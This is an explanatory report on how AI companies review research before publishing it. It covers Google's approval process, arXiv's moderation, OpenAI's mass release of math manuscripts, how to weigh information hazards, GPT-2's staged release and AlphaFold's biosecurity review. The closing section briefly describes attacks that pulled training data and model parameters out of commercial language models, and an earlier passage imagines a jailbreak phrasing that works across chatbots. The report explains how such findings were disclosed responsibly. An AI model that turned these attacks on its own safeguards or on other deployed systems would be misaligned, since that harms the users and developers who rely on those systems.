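# How AI companies review their own research before publication

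## What publication review is and why it matters in machine learning

Publication review is a company's internal check of a paper, report or post by its staff before the company releases it. Before a researcher at an AI company can put a finished paper online, someone with the authority to approve it must agree, and that person can ask for changes, delay the paper or refuse it. Drug makers and defence contractors do much the same with their scientists' work. The practice matters more in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, because results there often reach readers without any other serious check, and because a handful of companies build most of the leading systems.

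In publication review, an author's own employer reviews a paper, usually before it is submitted to a conference. This is easy to confuse with peer review, in which a journal or conference asks independent specialists to judge whether the work is sound and new enough to publish. An author rejected by one conference can submit to another, but an employee whose company refuses permission to publish has no second company to ask.

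Research ethics boards, which American universities call institutional review boards, have a different job. Before a study starts, they review how researchers will treat participants, including consent and risk. A paper on faster training methods involves no human participants, so it doesn't go to an ethics board, but it still needs the company's permission to be published.

A company also decides whether to release a model, which means letting customers use it or download its "weights", the learned numbers that make it work. It can sell access to a model for years without disclosing how it built it, or publish results from a model that nobody outside the company can use.

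### From result to reader

Machine learning researchers compete for places at conferences, where reviewers take months to decide. Many authors share their work sooner as a preprint, a paper that anyone can read before or without peer review. They usually post it on a free server called arXiv (pronounced "archive") and may submit it to a conference around the same time, later, or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, preprint servers accounted for about 62,500 AI publications in 2024, slightly more than the 62,000 in conference proceedings. Some of those preprints will since have appeared at a conference or in a journal.

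Companies can also publish on their own websites, in blog posts or technical reports. A technical report looks like a scientific paper and describes a system the company has built, but it is often never presented at a conference. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) looked for signs that companies were moving toward this kind of publishing. They measured the share of papers at ten leading AI conferences whose acknowledgements named a company as funder. That share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, which could mean that large technology companies were turning to their own channels. They also note that OpenAI and the French developer Mistral already publish mostly that way. The drop is weak evidence of a shift, because it is only two percentage points over two years and a count of acknowledgements tends to miss papers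 that employees wrote on salary, without a grant to acknowledge.

In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on its website, presenting results that each settled or substantially advanced a long-standing open problem. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company put the 722 manuscripts in a public folder on the code-sharing site GitHub on 6 October and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

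Mathematics is easier to check because the proof is on the page, where any reader with the training can look for mistakes. But if a company reports how often an unreleased model misled its testers, readers have only the report, because the evidence is on the company's computers.

### What arXiv checks

arXiv checks submissions only lightly. Its recruitment page, *Volunteer Moderators*, describes hundreds of unpaid subject experts who give submissions "quick checks" and, on a typical day, may screen ten papers in about ten minutes. They check whether a paper is in the right subject category and whether professional researchers would plausibly want to read it. If nothing seems wrong, the moderator does nothing and arXiv posts the paper.

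arXiv's moderators may reject papers that appear to be plagiarised or falsified, or to contain no original research. They do not rerun experiments or check proofs, and they cannot know what an author's employer removed. arXiv's published reasons for declining a paper do not include that the research is dangerous, although arXiv reserves the right to decline any paper. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it treats the paper as part of the permanent record and considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to agree to the licence. A company that wants to keep something private therefore has to catch it before posting the paper.

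arXiv has tightened its rules several times since late 2025, mostly because AI tools have made papers so cheap to write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 in the same month two years earlier, and almost 9,000 support tickets to go with them. The main changes, in order:

- From 31 October 2025, under the notice *Attention Authors* (2025), the computer science section takes review articles and position papers (essays that argue for a view) only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review.
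- In January 2026 arXiv began to require that new authors find an existing author to endorse them. An academic email address used to be enough, as the journalist Gault (2026) noted in a survey of the changes.
- Since 11 February 2026 every paper must be in English or come with a full English translation, a rule that drew record protest from scientists, according to Physics Today (2026).
- In May 2026, 404 Media reported, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote for them. Invented references count, and so do stray remarks from the chatbot, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers, an example that CERN Courier (2026) gave.
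- Since 1 October 2026 an author may submit two papers per calendar month and have three active submissions at a time. arXiv calls this a stopgap.

These rules address a real problem. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson traced the May penalty to a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in posted papers. But the rules are suited to catching carelessness and bulk submissions. A well-staffed company laboratory will easily meet most of them, and none of them tests whether a polished paper is correct or complete.

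Two of the changes may push company writing further from arXiv. A company team that wants to post a position paper arguing for a policy must now get it accepted by a conference first, but it can publish the same essay on the company's blog the same day. The monthly limit on submissions took effect five days before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on GitHub. The limit may not be why OpenAI chose GitHub, but a single submitter would have needed thirty years to post them all on arXiv.

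Conference review can still follow, and it does catch errors, but it can do little about omissions. Conference reviewers read the version that the company approved, and nothing in it shows them whether the company removed a result during its own review.

### Where the company is the only gate

How much of AI research is in this position depends on whether one counts models or papers. Companies made 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025. Academia made one, companies and universities made five together, and two came from elsewhere. OpenAI alone accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. Stanford HAI used a list that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand, so these figures are a rough guide, not a complete count.

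Developers have also become less open about their models. They released 80 of the 95 models without the training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of the most expensive systems.

Most AI papers, however, come from academia, which wrote 68.1% of the 2024 publications whose authors' affiliations are known. Industry wrote 11.5%, and even in the United States its share was only about a quarter. Most AI research therefore does not go through a company's publication review. A university group without company co-authors answers to its institution and funders, and no company reviews its paper before publication.

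Stanford HAI credited industry with 17 of the hundred most-cited AI publications in 2021, 19 in 2022 and just six in 2024. The 2024 figure understates how many of these papers needed a company's permission to be published. The same chapter credits Google alone with seven, so the six must exclude papers that company staff wrote with academics, which also need permission because one of the authors works at the company. At least seven of the top hundred papers in 2024 therefore went through a company's review, and the number is probably higher because Microsoft contributed to five.

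The fall from 19 to six might mean that companies were holding back their best work, that more of their best work had university co-authors, or that academics wrote better papers. Citation counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Older data suggest that company-funded papers tend to be more influential. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded conference papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. The difference may reflect computing budgets as much as quality.

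Publication review controls what the public learns about things known only inside a company: how it trained a leading model, what it saw in versions it never released, what its safety tests found, and what its logs record about how people use the product. Outsiders can learn some of this by studying released models. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, a paid connection that lets other people's programs send the model questions. An academic who studies a model's answers this way can publish without going through the company's review, but sees only the finished product. Apart from leaks and other ways around review, the public depends on the company to release information about what came before that product.

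### Three purposes, and how to tell them apart

A company might hold back or alter a paper for any of three reasons. The paper may contain an information hazard, which is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. It may reveal something a competitor could use. Or it may embarrass the company or expose it to legal trouble. None of these reasons is improper in itself. Few people want instructions for making a pathogen to be published, a company that pays for research can reasonably protect its trade secrets, and a lawyer who stops a paper from revealing users' private messages protects those users.

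All three reasons look the same to outsiders, who see either no paper or a less detailed one, and the first is a much better public explanation than the other two. A company's stated reason is therefore weak evidence. Its conduct is better evidence, and five signs are worth looking for.

| Mark | Danger | Commercial advantage | Reputation and legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Specialists in the hazard, such as security or biology staff | Research and product managers | Legal, policy and public relations staff |
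| What they cut | Working details, such as attack code or a laboratory protocol | Methods, data and scale that a rival could copy | Unwelcome findings, product names, blunt wording |
| Whether the criteria are public | They can be, at least in outline | In outline only, since the detail would show rivals what is valuable | Seldom, since the list would itself embarrass |
| Whether the same rule covers rivals' products | Yes | No; a rival's weakness costs nothing to reveal | Usually no, though fear of a lawsuit can protect rivals too |
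| What ends a hold | A fix or a working defence | A product launch, a patent filing or the end of an embargo | Often nothing, unless the controversy fades or the lawsuit ends |

Suppose a company's staff write a paper about a phrasing that makes its chatbot explain how to build a weapon, and that also works on two competitors' chatbots. Reviewers worried about danger would remove the phrasing, warn all three companies, and allow publication after the fixes, with every product named. Reviewers worried about reputation would be tempted to keep the competitors in the paper and remove their own chatbot. If the paper also described an unusually good filter that the company had built in response, reviewers worried about competition would keep the embarrassing finding and cut the filter.

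Who decides whether a paper can be published is probably the weakest sign of why a company is reviewing it. A safety review may need lawyers because export law covers some technical information, and in a small company one executive may decide every case, whatever the reason for the review. Still, sending papers on listed subjects to public relations staff, as Google did under the sensitive-topics review it added in 2020, is some evidence of the company's reasons. The end of a hold can also be misleading, because a competitor publishing the same finding removes much of the reason for a hold, whether it was for secrecy or safety.

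An attack that works on a competitor's model can hurt as many people as one that works on the company's own, so a company that freely publishes the first kind but withholds the second should explain why. It might answer that it can fix only its own product and needs time to do so. That is a fair reason to wait until the fix is done, but the company needs another reason to withhold the research any longer.

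Outsiders can rarely check a single paper against all five marks. They can read any criteria a company has published and, with patience, compare how its papers treat its own products and other people's. But they generally learn who made the decisions, and which sentences those people cut, only from an author, a former employee or a leaked draft.

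## How a draft moves from author to release

Outsiders know more about Google's publication review than about any other AI company's, mainly because its handling of a paper by the company's ethics researchers led to a public dispute. During that dispute, between December 2020 and February 2021, reporters obtained internal emails, policy pages and a recording of a staff meeting that show how the process worked at the time. Google revised the process later in 2021, so some steps may have changed.

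Publishing was once part of Google's pitch to recruits. In Google Research's *Can You Publish at Google?* (2008), a researcher who interviewed applicants wanted to "dispel the myth that it is hard" to publish there. The researcher saw a greater risk that authors would be drawn into turning their results into products and never write them up.

### One draft through PubApprove

Suppose that in autumn 2020 a Google researcher has written a paper on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and wants to submit it to a conference.

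Colleagues usually read a draft first. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and left in December 2020 in a dispute over her paper, had sent her draft to more than 30 researchers. She had also told the public relations and policy staff about the idea before she wrote anything. Two months later, they had asked for updates but sent no comments, according to her email in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

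The formal review starts when the author enters the paper in PubApprove, Google's internal system for requesting permission to publish. In an email that Platformer also printed, Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's research division, said that every paper staff submit outside the company has to go through review and that reviewers need two weeks. Machine learning researchers often run experiments until the night of a conference deadline, so the rule can take away an author's last two weeks of work. Staff disputed that Google enforced the rule, and Vice's *Google's firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* mentioned data they had collected on its enforcement.

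Eight current and former employees told the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin in December 2020 that the standard check covers pitfalls such as revealing trade secrets. A language model paper could reveal them by giving the size of a training dataset or describing a product before its launch. The employees mentioned trade secrets only as an example, so the check may well cover patents too. Any company has reason to look for patentable inventions at this stage, because an inventor who publishes before applying generally loses the right to a patent in Europe and has one year to apply in the United States.

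Approval can then be quick. Vice reports that Gebru submitted her paper on 7 October and got approval the next day, though a staff letter quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) puts the approval in September. According to the letter, her manager, Samy Bengio, and an expert in the subject approved it. The approvers named do not include a lawyer or policy officer.

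A paper on a listed subject then goes to legal, policy and public relations staff for the sensitive-topics review. Three employees told Dave and Dastin that this policy began in June 2020. The list covered dozens of issues, including China and bias in Google's own services, so a paper about biased output from language models would probably need this review. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reports that a Google employee called the review of one paper a "long-haul", with more than 100 emails between authors and reviewers.

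In practice, an approval in PubApprove was provisional, because senior managers could still object. Dave and Dastin reported that one of them read a study of content recommendation shortly before publication and told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Gebru's paper had already been approved and submitted to the conference when a team drawn from several departments reviewed it. Dean and another executive then decided against it.

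The draft can end up in one of five ways:

| Outcome | What it means for the paper | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The authors submit it as written | Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors |
| Edits | The authors change or cut passages first | Authors of a paper on foreign languages softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes, according to Insurance Journal |
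| Delay | The paper waits while authors and reviewers negotiate | The paper that took more than 100 emails |
| Removal of names | The paper can appear, but without its Google authors | Managers gave Gebru and her colleagues this as the alternative to retracting, according to the letter in VentureBeat |
| Refusal | Google does not allow the submission | Dean wrote that reviewers find some papers "unsuitable for submission" |

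Removing authors' names is an odd remedy because the finding is still published. It does little to protect against dangerous information or the loss of a trade secret, since readers can use either without knowing who employed the author. It makes more sense if the company wants to avoid appearing to endorse the paper. Dean gave a different reason for the decision on Gebru's paper, saying that the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of Google's standard for publication. A company might also remove names because it thought a paper was poor and didn't want to be associated with it, so the removal alone doesn't show which motive the company had.

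Authors may not learn much about reviewers' reasons. Gebru wrote that her manager could read her the feedback from a "privileged and confidential document", and that she was not supposed to know who had contributed to it. Dean's account is largely consistent with hers. He wrote that the authors received feedback, and that Gebru had demanded the exact comments and the names of everyone consulted. Academic peer reviewers are also usually anonymous, but they send their comments in writing, and the author can answer them point by point. An author at Google who never sees the text of an objection can't show that it is based on a misreading.

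### What Google changed in 2021

In February 2021, managers of Google's research division promised staff a clearer process. Reuters heard a recording of the meeting and reported on it in *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, published by BusinessLIVE. Maggie Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and help scientists navigate the reviews. She expected to introduce it everywhere by the end of June and said most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean conceded that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules.

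A questionnaire like this could let authors know at the start that a project will need legal review, so that they can plan for it instead of finding out in the week of the deadline. It does not change who makes the decision or whether the author can appeal. Much also depends on the questions, which the BusinessLIVE account does not include. Asking whether a paper describes a working attack serves a different purpose from asking whether it mentions a Google product.

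Google could also vet many papers without breaking the promise about "most papers." Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that the company had published more than 3,300 research papers since 2018, or about 16 a week over four years. If just under half of them needed extra review, Johnson's statement would still be true, and legal and policy staff would be reading seven or eight papers a week. The real share may be far smaller. The choice of papers would also matter, since reviewing only one in fifty could still catch nearly every paper critical of Google's products.

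In half a sentence of its report, Google says it updated its research review "to increase consistency and transparency" after "a prominent researcher" left. The passage gives no steps or criteria, which is odd for a change meant to increase transparency, although Google may have explained the changes more fully to its staff.

The same report is much more forthcoming about three tiers of review for Google's projects and products, which are easy to mistake for the publication process:

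1. Product teams have their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety.
2. A central Responsible Innovation team and several committees advise on or review projects. A Privacy Advisory Council reviews every project for privacy problems, and a Health Ethics Committee advises on health products and health research.
3. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior product, research and business executives, takes the hardest cases and those likely to set a precedent.

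These bodies mainly decide what Google may build and sell. In the second tier, for example, a committee in Google's cloud business concluded in 2019 that a product for judging creditworthiness could discriminate by gender and race, and it reaffirmed the decision a year later. Another cloud committee, whose four senior executives must all agree, turned down many customer requests for similar custom systems. Google therefore told the public more about how it decides whether to sell a credit model than about its process for approving papers.

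The tiers can still affect what gets published, because they act earlier. In 2021 the top council considered large language models and ruled that research on them "could continue cautiously", but that Google should not launch any such model without a full review under its AI principles. If the council had stopped the research, PubApprove would have had no drafts to handle. A decision like that is also harder for outsiders to notice than a refused paper, because there is no finished manuscript to leak and no author with a finding to defend.

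### Why the reviewers' place in the company matters

A research manager benefits when the team publishes. A policy officer, whose job is to keep the company out of trouble with governments, will be criticized if a paper embarrasses the company at a hearing, but probably not if a useful paper never appears. The manager could approve a draft that the officer rejects, even if both act in good faith. The outcome of a review can therefore depend on which department the reviewer belongs to and who decides that reviewer's pay and promotion.

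This concern came up in August 2026, when Google announced that it was transferring a team of roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to global affairs, the division in charge of lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gave early September as the date of the transfer and described it as part of a wider reorganisation. Pichai and Hassabis had announced changes to the DeepMind teams on 5 August in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

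*Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026) describes a team that tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report based on the internal email announcing the team's move out of DeepMind. Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the developers of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

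Google had reasoned differently two years earlier. In April 2024, it explained in *Building for our AI future* that it was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built". The 2024 and 2026 teams may not be the same people, and Google may have had good reasons to change its mind. But if being near the developers helped safety staff in 2024, the staff who feared losing sight of the models in 2026 had a reasonable concern, and Google's answer did not address it.

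None of this makes the team part of publication review. Its reported work is testing and research, and Drecksler doesn't list approving other people's papers among its duties. The reporting does not support the idea that lobbyists now approve DeepMind's papers, though headlines about a safety team moving into the lobbying division could easily leave that impression.

The move may matter more to the team's own papers. At Google in 2020, an author's manager was one of the people who approved a draft, and senior executives could overrule that approval. If the process still works that way, a study of how chatbots affect vulnerable users now needs approval from managers who answer to the head of lobbying and policy. Even if nobody orders changes, its authors might find that their department places little value on papers that make regulators' questions harder to answer. Comparing the team's papers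 over the next few years with those it published at DeepMind, including how often they name Google's own products, could show whether the move has had an effect.

### Facebook's review starts earlier

Facebook, now Meta, built its best-known research review after a scandal over a 2012 experiment. For a week that January, the company changed how many positive and negative posts nearly 700,000 users saw, to test whether emotions spread through the news feed. A scientific journal published the results in 2014 as a study of "emotional contagion", and many readers were angry that Facebook had not asked those users for specific consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked on the study, had concluded that its ethics board did not need to review it because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

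Later that year Facebook announced stricter rules. Proposals to study particular groups of people, or deeply personal matters such as emotions, would need an enhanced review by a panel that included senior researchers and staff from engineering, legal, privacy and policy. *Evolving the IRB*, a 2016 article by two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, describes the training and the review steps. Facebook modelled its process partly on the institutional review board (IRB).

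Facebook's panel and Google's sensitive-topics review both use the subject of the work to decide what needs a closer look, and both involve lawyers and policy staff. The important difference is that Facebook's reviewers look at a proposal before the study begins, while Google's see a finished paper with its conclusions. Because nobody knows the result at the proposal stage, Facebook's reviewers can't reject a study because they dislike the finding, though they can still reject a question whose answer they fear. Facebook's process was also meant to protect the people in the experiment, and passing it does not alone give an author permission to publish.

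Microsoft also has an ethics board for research involving people. OpenAI and Anthropic have published broad positions on what they will release. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish work on making models more capable. Neither document explains who reads a draft, how long they have, or what an author can do about a refusal.

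### Papers, blog posts and 722 manuscripts

The rule in Dean's email was for papers that staff submit outside the company, and he did not say there whether Google's blog posts also need approval through PubApprove. A blog post or technical report on a company's own site has no conference deadline or independent reviewers. The company chooses the date, often to match a product launch, and speaks in its own name, which gives communications staff and lawyers more reason to edit the text. It can also correct or delete the page at any time, while a conference or arXiv keeps a record.

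A company's own check for errors matters more when no independent review follows it. That check was unusually difficult for OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics manuscripts, which an unreleased AI model had written. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the output into 372 groups of results. At its 2018–2021 publication rate, Google as a whole would have needed more than ten months to publish as many papers.

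Producing the results took far less work than checking them. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that each result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium subscription. A mathematician checking one manuscript per working day, an optimistic pace for research-level proofs, would need about three years to check them all. Software can do some of this work when someone has formalised a proof, meaning rewritten it in a language that lets a computer verify every step. OpenAI warned that results without a formalised proof might contain errors.

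The first error to come to light, within a day, was the sign error in one manuscript, which also invalidated the two that depended on it. OpenAI had published all three at once. Human authors also build on their own earlier papers, but usually over years, which gives other people time to find a mistake in the first one. Retraction Watch linked to one withdrawn manuscript whose folder name includes the date 18 September. If the model finished it that day, OpenAI had 18 days to check it before release. That is slightly more than the two weeks Google asks for, but OpenAI had hundreds of other manuscripts to check in the same period.

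Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only what OpenAI had withdrawn after one day, so it is a poor measure of how many errors remain. OpenAI recorded the withdrawal in a public change log. It also had not presented the collection as finished work. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026). There is a good case for publishing pure mathematics this way, since a wrong proof about abstract shapes will mostly waste specialists' time, and waiting three years would have kept many correct results from them.

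This standard is much looser than the one Dean described in 2020, when Google rejected a paper, which some 30 colleagues had read, for leaving out relevant research. The companies and their kinds of work were different, so the contrast doesn't prove that either acted in bad faith. But "quality" clearly leaves a company a lot of discretion. It can post a manuscript it wants to publish with a warning that the work may be wrong, and it can find a gap in the references of almost any paper it would rather not publish.

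## Review for dangerous content

A reviewer who thinks a paper is dangerous has to predict what strangers will do with it, whereas one who finds an error in a proof can point to the faulty line. The reviewer may never learn whether the prediction was right. If the company publishes the paper and nothing seems to happen, there may have been no danger, or attackers may have succeeded and kept quiet. If the company withholds the paper, nobody learns what publication would have done.

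### What the reviewer has to estimate

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for predicting whether publishing a result would help people who want to misuse it more than people trying to stop them. A reviewer needs to estimate who gains from the information, how much it adds to what is already public, whether defenders can make better use of it than attackers, and how soon someone else will find it.

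Publishing a dangerous result most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to have worked it out themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone" of capability. An intelligence agency with its own researchers may already know the result, and someone with no training may not be able to follow the paper. Who falls in the zone depends on what is released. A new idea mostly helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it, while working code helps people who could not have written it, and a trained model helps people who could not have paid for the training. A company can therefore publish the idea but withhold the code, which prevents the least skilled attackers from using the idea at least until someone else writes a version.

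How much a paper helps an attacker depends on what they could get elsewhere, from textbooks, earlier papers or other attackers. It also depends on whether the paper contains everything needed to do harm or is useless without a laboratory, a large budget or years of practice. Research on defences needs the same check, since people can use a detector's design to work out how to avoid it.

Publication helps defenders only if they can act on what they learn. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to millions of machines overnight. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks. They thought AI misuse was often similarly hard to fix. For example, criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's habit of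 trusting familiar voices, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

That conclusion still holds for fake voices, but it fits less well for some of the most worrying AI research of 2026, which concerns flaws in software and ciphers that owners can sometimes repair. The framework also leaves out every benefit of publishing except security. A paper that slightly helps fraudsters may still be worth releasing if it helps doctors a great deal, so reviewers can't decide whether to publish from a hazard estimate alone.

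### How much time a hold gains

Rediscovery time is how long it takes someone else to find and publish a result that a company has held back. If it is short, a hold achieves little. The effect of a hold is easy to calculate on the assumption that rediscovery time is exponential, meaning that the chance of rediscovery in the coming week is the same however long the company has already waited.

Let T be the mean rediscovery time and E the length of the hold. The public gets the result either when the hold ends or when someone else publishes, whichever comes first. The chance that nobody has published after t months is e^(−t/T), where e is about 2.718. Adding up that chance over every moment from the start of the hold to its end gives the expected delay:

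T(1 − e^(−E/T))

For a hold of six months, the results are:

| Mean rediscovery time | Expected delay | Chance that someone else publishes first | Extra delay from a seventh month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.9 months | 95% | About 1 day |
| 6 months | 3.8 months | 63% | About 10 days |
| 24 months | 5.3 months | 22% | About 23 days |

The expected delay from withholding a result is at most T, the average time rivals would take to find it themselves. If T is two months, withholding the result forever delays them by two months on average, and withholding it for six months achieves nearly all of that delay.

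T also shrinks as more people work on a problem. If three independent groups would each need six months on average, the first will finish in two months on average, which moves the company from the middle row of the table to the top one. A reviewer who considers only the closest competitor will therefore overestimate the benefit of a hold.

Leaks shorten a hold in the same way rediscovery does. In 2022 Stability AI began offering its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Suppose rediscovery would take 24 months on average and a leak six. The average time until one or the other happens is then 4.8 months, and a six-month hold gains an average of 3.4 months, compared with 5.3 if leaks were impossible.

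The formula also assumes that whoever rediscovers the result will publish it at once, but an attacker will probably keep quiet and use it. The hold then looks successful because nothing has appeared in public, while the people who could have defended themselves remain unaware. This is the main argument against long holds on anything that has a fix.

But a responsible company that rediscovers a dangerous result might also wait to publish it. If every company held such results for six months after finding them, the second company's six months would end after the first's. The result would therefore stay private for the full six months, however soon the second company found it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue on similar grounds that reviewers should ignore the excuse that someone else will soon publish anyway, and that researchers should ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

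This is a good rule for a shared policy, but a company deciding alone can't assume that its rivals will follow it. If rivals would take two months on average to rediscover a result, a six-month hold delays publication by an average of 1.9 months when one company acts alone and by six months when all of them do. If rediscovery would take 24 months on average, the difference is only 0.7 months. Agreement between companies therefore matters most for results that several of them are about to find.

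### GPT-2, a hold with nobody to fix the problem

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first widely publicized case of an AI company holding back its work because it might be misused. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs. It is weak by today's standards, but OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse.

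OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the three larger of the model's four versions, along with most of the training data. The decision was therefore mostly about whether to release a model, not whether to publish research. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) records the schedule. OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

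During those months OpenAI looked for signs of misuse. It divided possible attackers into people with little skill, people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. It found some talk of misuse in public forums, mostly from people who showed little understanding of the technology, but no clear sign that anyone was carrying it out. The talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the initial interest to media coverage of the release, which suggests that announcing a hold can draw the attention of people with bad intentions.

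The staged release gave OpenAI useful evidence by letting it watch what people did with one version of GPT-2 before deciding on the next. Researchers at Cornell University who studied how readers respond to the model's text found diminishing returns from the larger versions. If a model twice the size is barely better at fooling people, withholding it prevents little harm. OpenAI had less evidence about the most capable attackers. It acknowledged that it had no good way to observe government-backed groups, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

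Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI also did not know the most important number in the calculation above, which was how long other laboratories would take to build similar systems, if they built them at all. It later had trouble finding out how replication attempts were going. In August two master's students at Brown University published a model similar to GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. A student at the Technical University of Munich had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The nine-month hold therefore gained about six months before an outsider released a comparable model, and it might have gained less if the Munich student had gone ahead.

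One of the Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan, complained to Shevlane and Dafoe that holds in software security often last only about a month. But that month is meant to give a company time to fix its product, and no company could fix the public's willingness to believe well-written text, so OpenAI had no natural date for ending the hold. It hoped that people would use the time to become more sceptical of what they read. It is hard to say whether anyone did, and the absence of visible misuse doesn't show that the hold worked, since there would also have been none if the model was harmless.

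### AlphaFold and the use of outside experts

DeepMind reviewed AlphaFold with similar worries in mind and then released it very openly. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which helps biologists work out what the protein does. In 2020, as the system neared a solution to this long-standing problem, DeepMind considered whether AlphaFold could also help someone cause harm, by accident or on purpose.

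*How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes the review by an internal committee that met every two weeks to evaluate DeepMind's projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating members included machine learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and security and policy staff. The members lacked expertise in much of the relevant biology, so DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

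DeepMind concluded from the consultation that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical obstacles would remain between a predicted structure and a working weapon. Many of the specialists also argued that free access would do the most good. DeepMind published two papers in the journal *Nature* and released the code. It also worked with a European public institute to build a free database, which had grown to more than 200 million predicted structures by 2022. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues knew of no misuse at that point.

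The outside specialists also persuaded DeepMind to publish AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions. The company had considered omitting them, but biologists explained why they needed those too, clearly labelled. A purely internal committee might well have approved the omission as a sensible precaution against misleading people.

Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 specialists for AlphaFold 3, a 2024 version that also predicts how proteins interact with DNA and other molecules. Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that staff compared the model with other AI tools and with the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of about 200,000 structures biologists worked out by experiment. They concluded that it posed no material increase in risk over the best tools already available. Outsiders can partly check this estimate, the second of the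 four (how much a release adds), because it compares the model with public resources.

Comparing each release with what is already available has a weakness, because every release changes the baseline for the next. Each new tool may add only a little to the last one, so a company could approve ten small steps that it would have refused as one large one. DeepMind was aware of this longer-term problem. Griffin and colleagues described a trial of screening users' requests on the AlphaFold 3 server, meant as practice for more powerful models that might need such screening.

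### Telling the owner first

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw in a system tells its owner and gives them a set time to fix it before publishing. The practice comes from software security. AI companies have used it with each other, because their researchers sometimes find weaknesses in competitors' products.

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce passages of its training data, including some people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, on 28 November. Their paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, named ChatGPT and described the attack. OpenAI could block the particular request the researchers had used, but that didn't remove the memorised text from the model.

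*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that outsiders could recover some of a commercial model's parameters through its paid API. The researchers got OpenAI's approval before extracting parameters from its models and deleted the data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they also did not publish the internal width of a ChatGPT model. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to make the attack harder.

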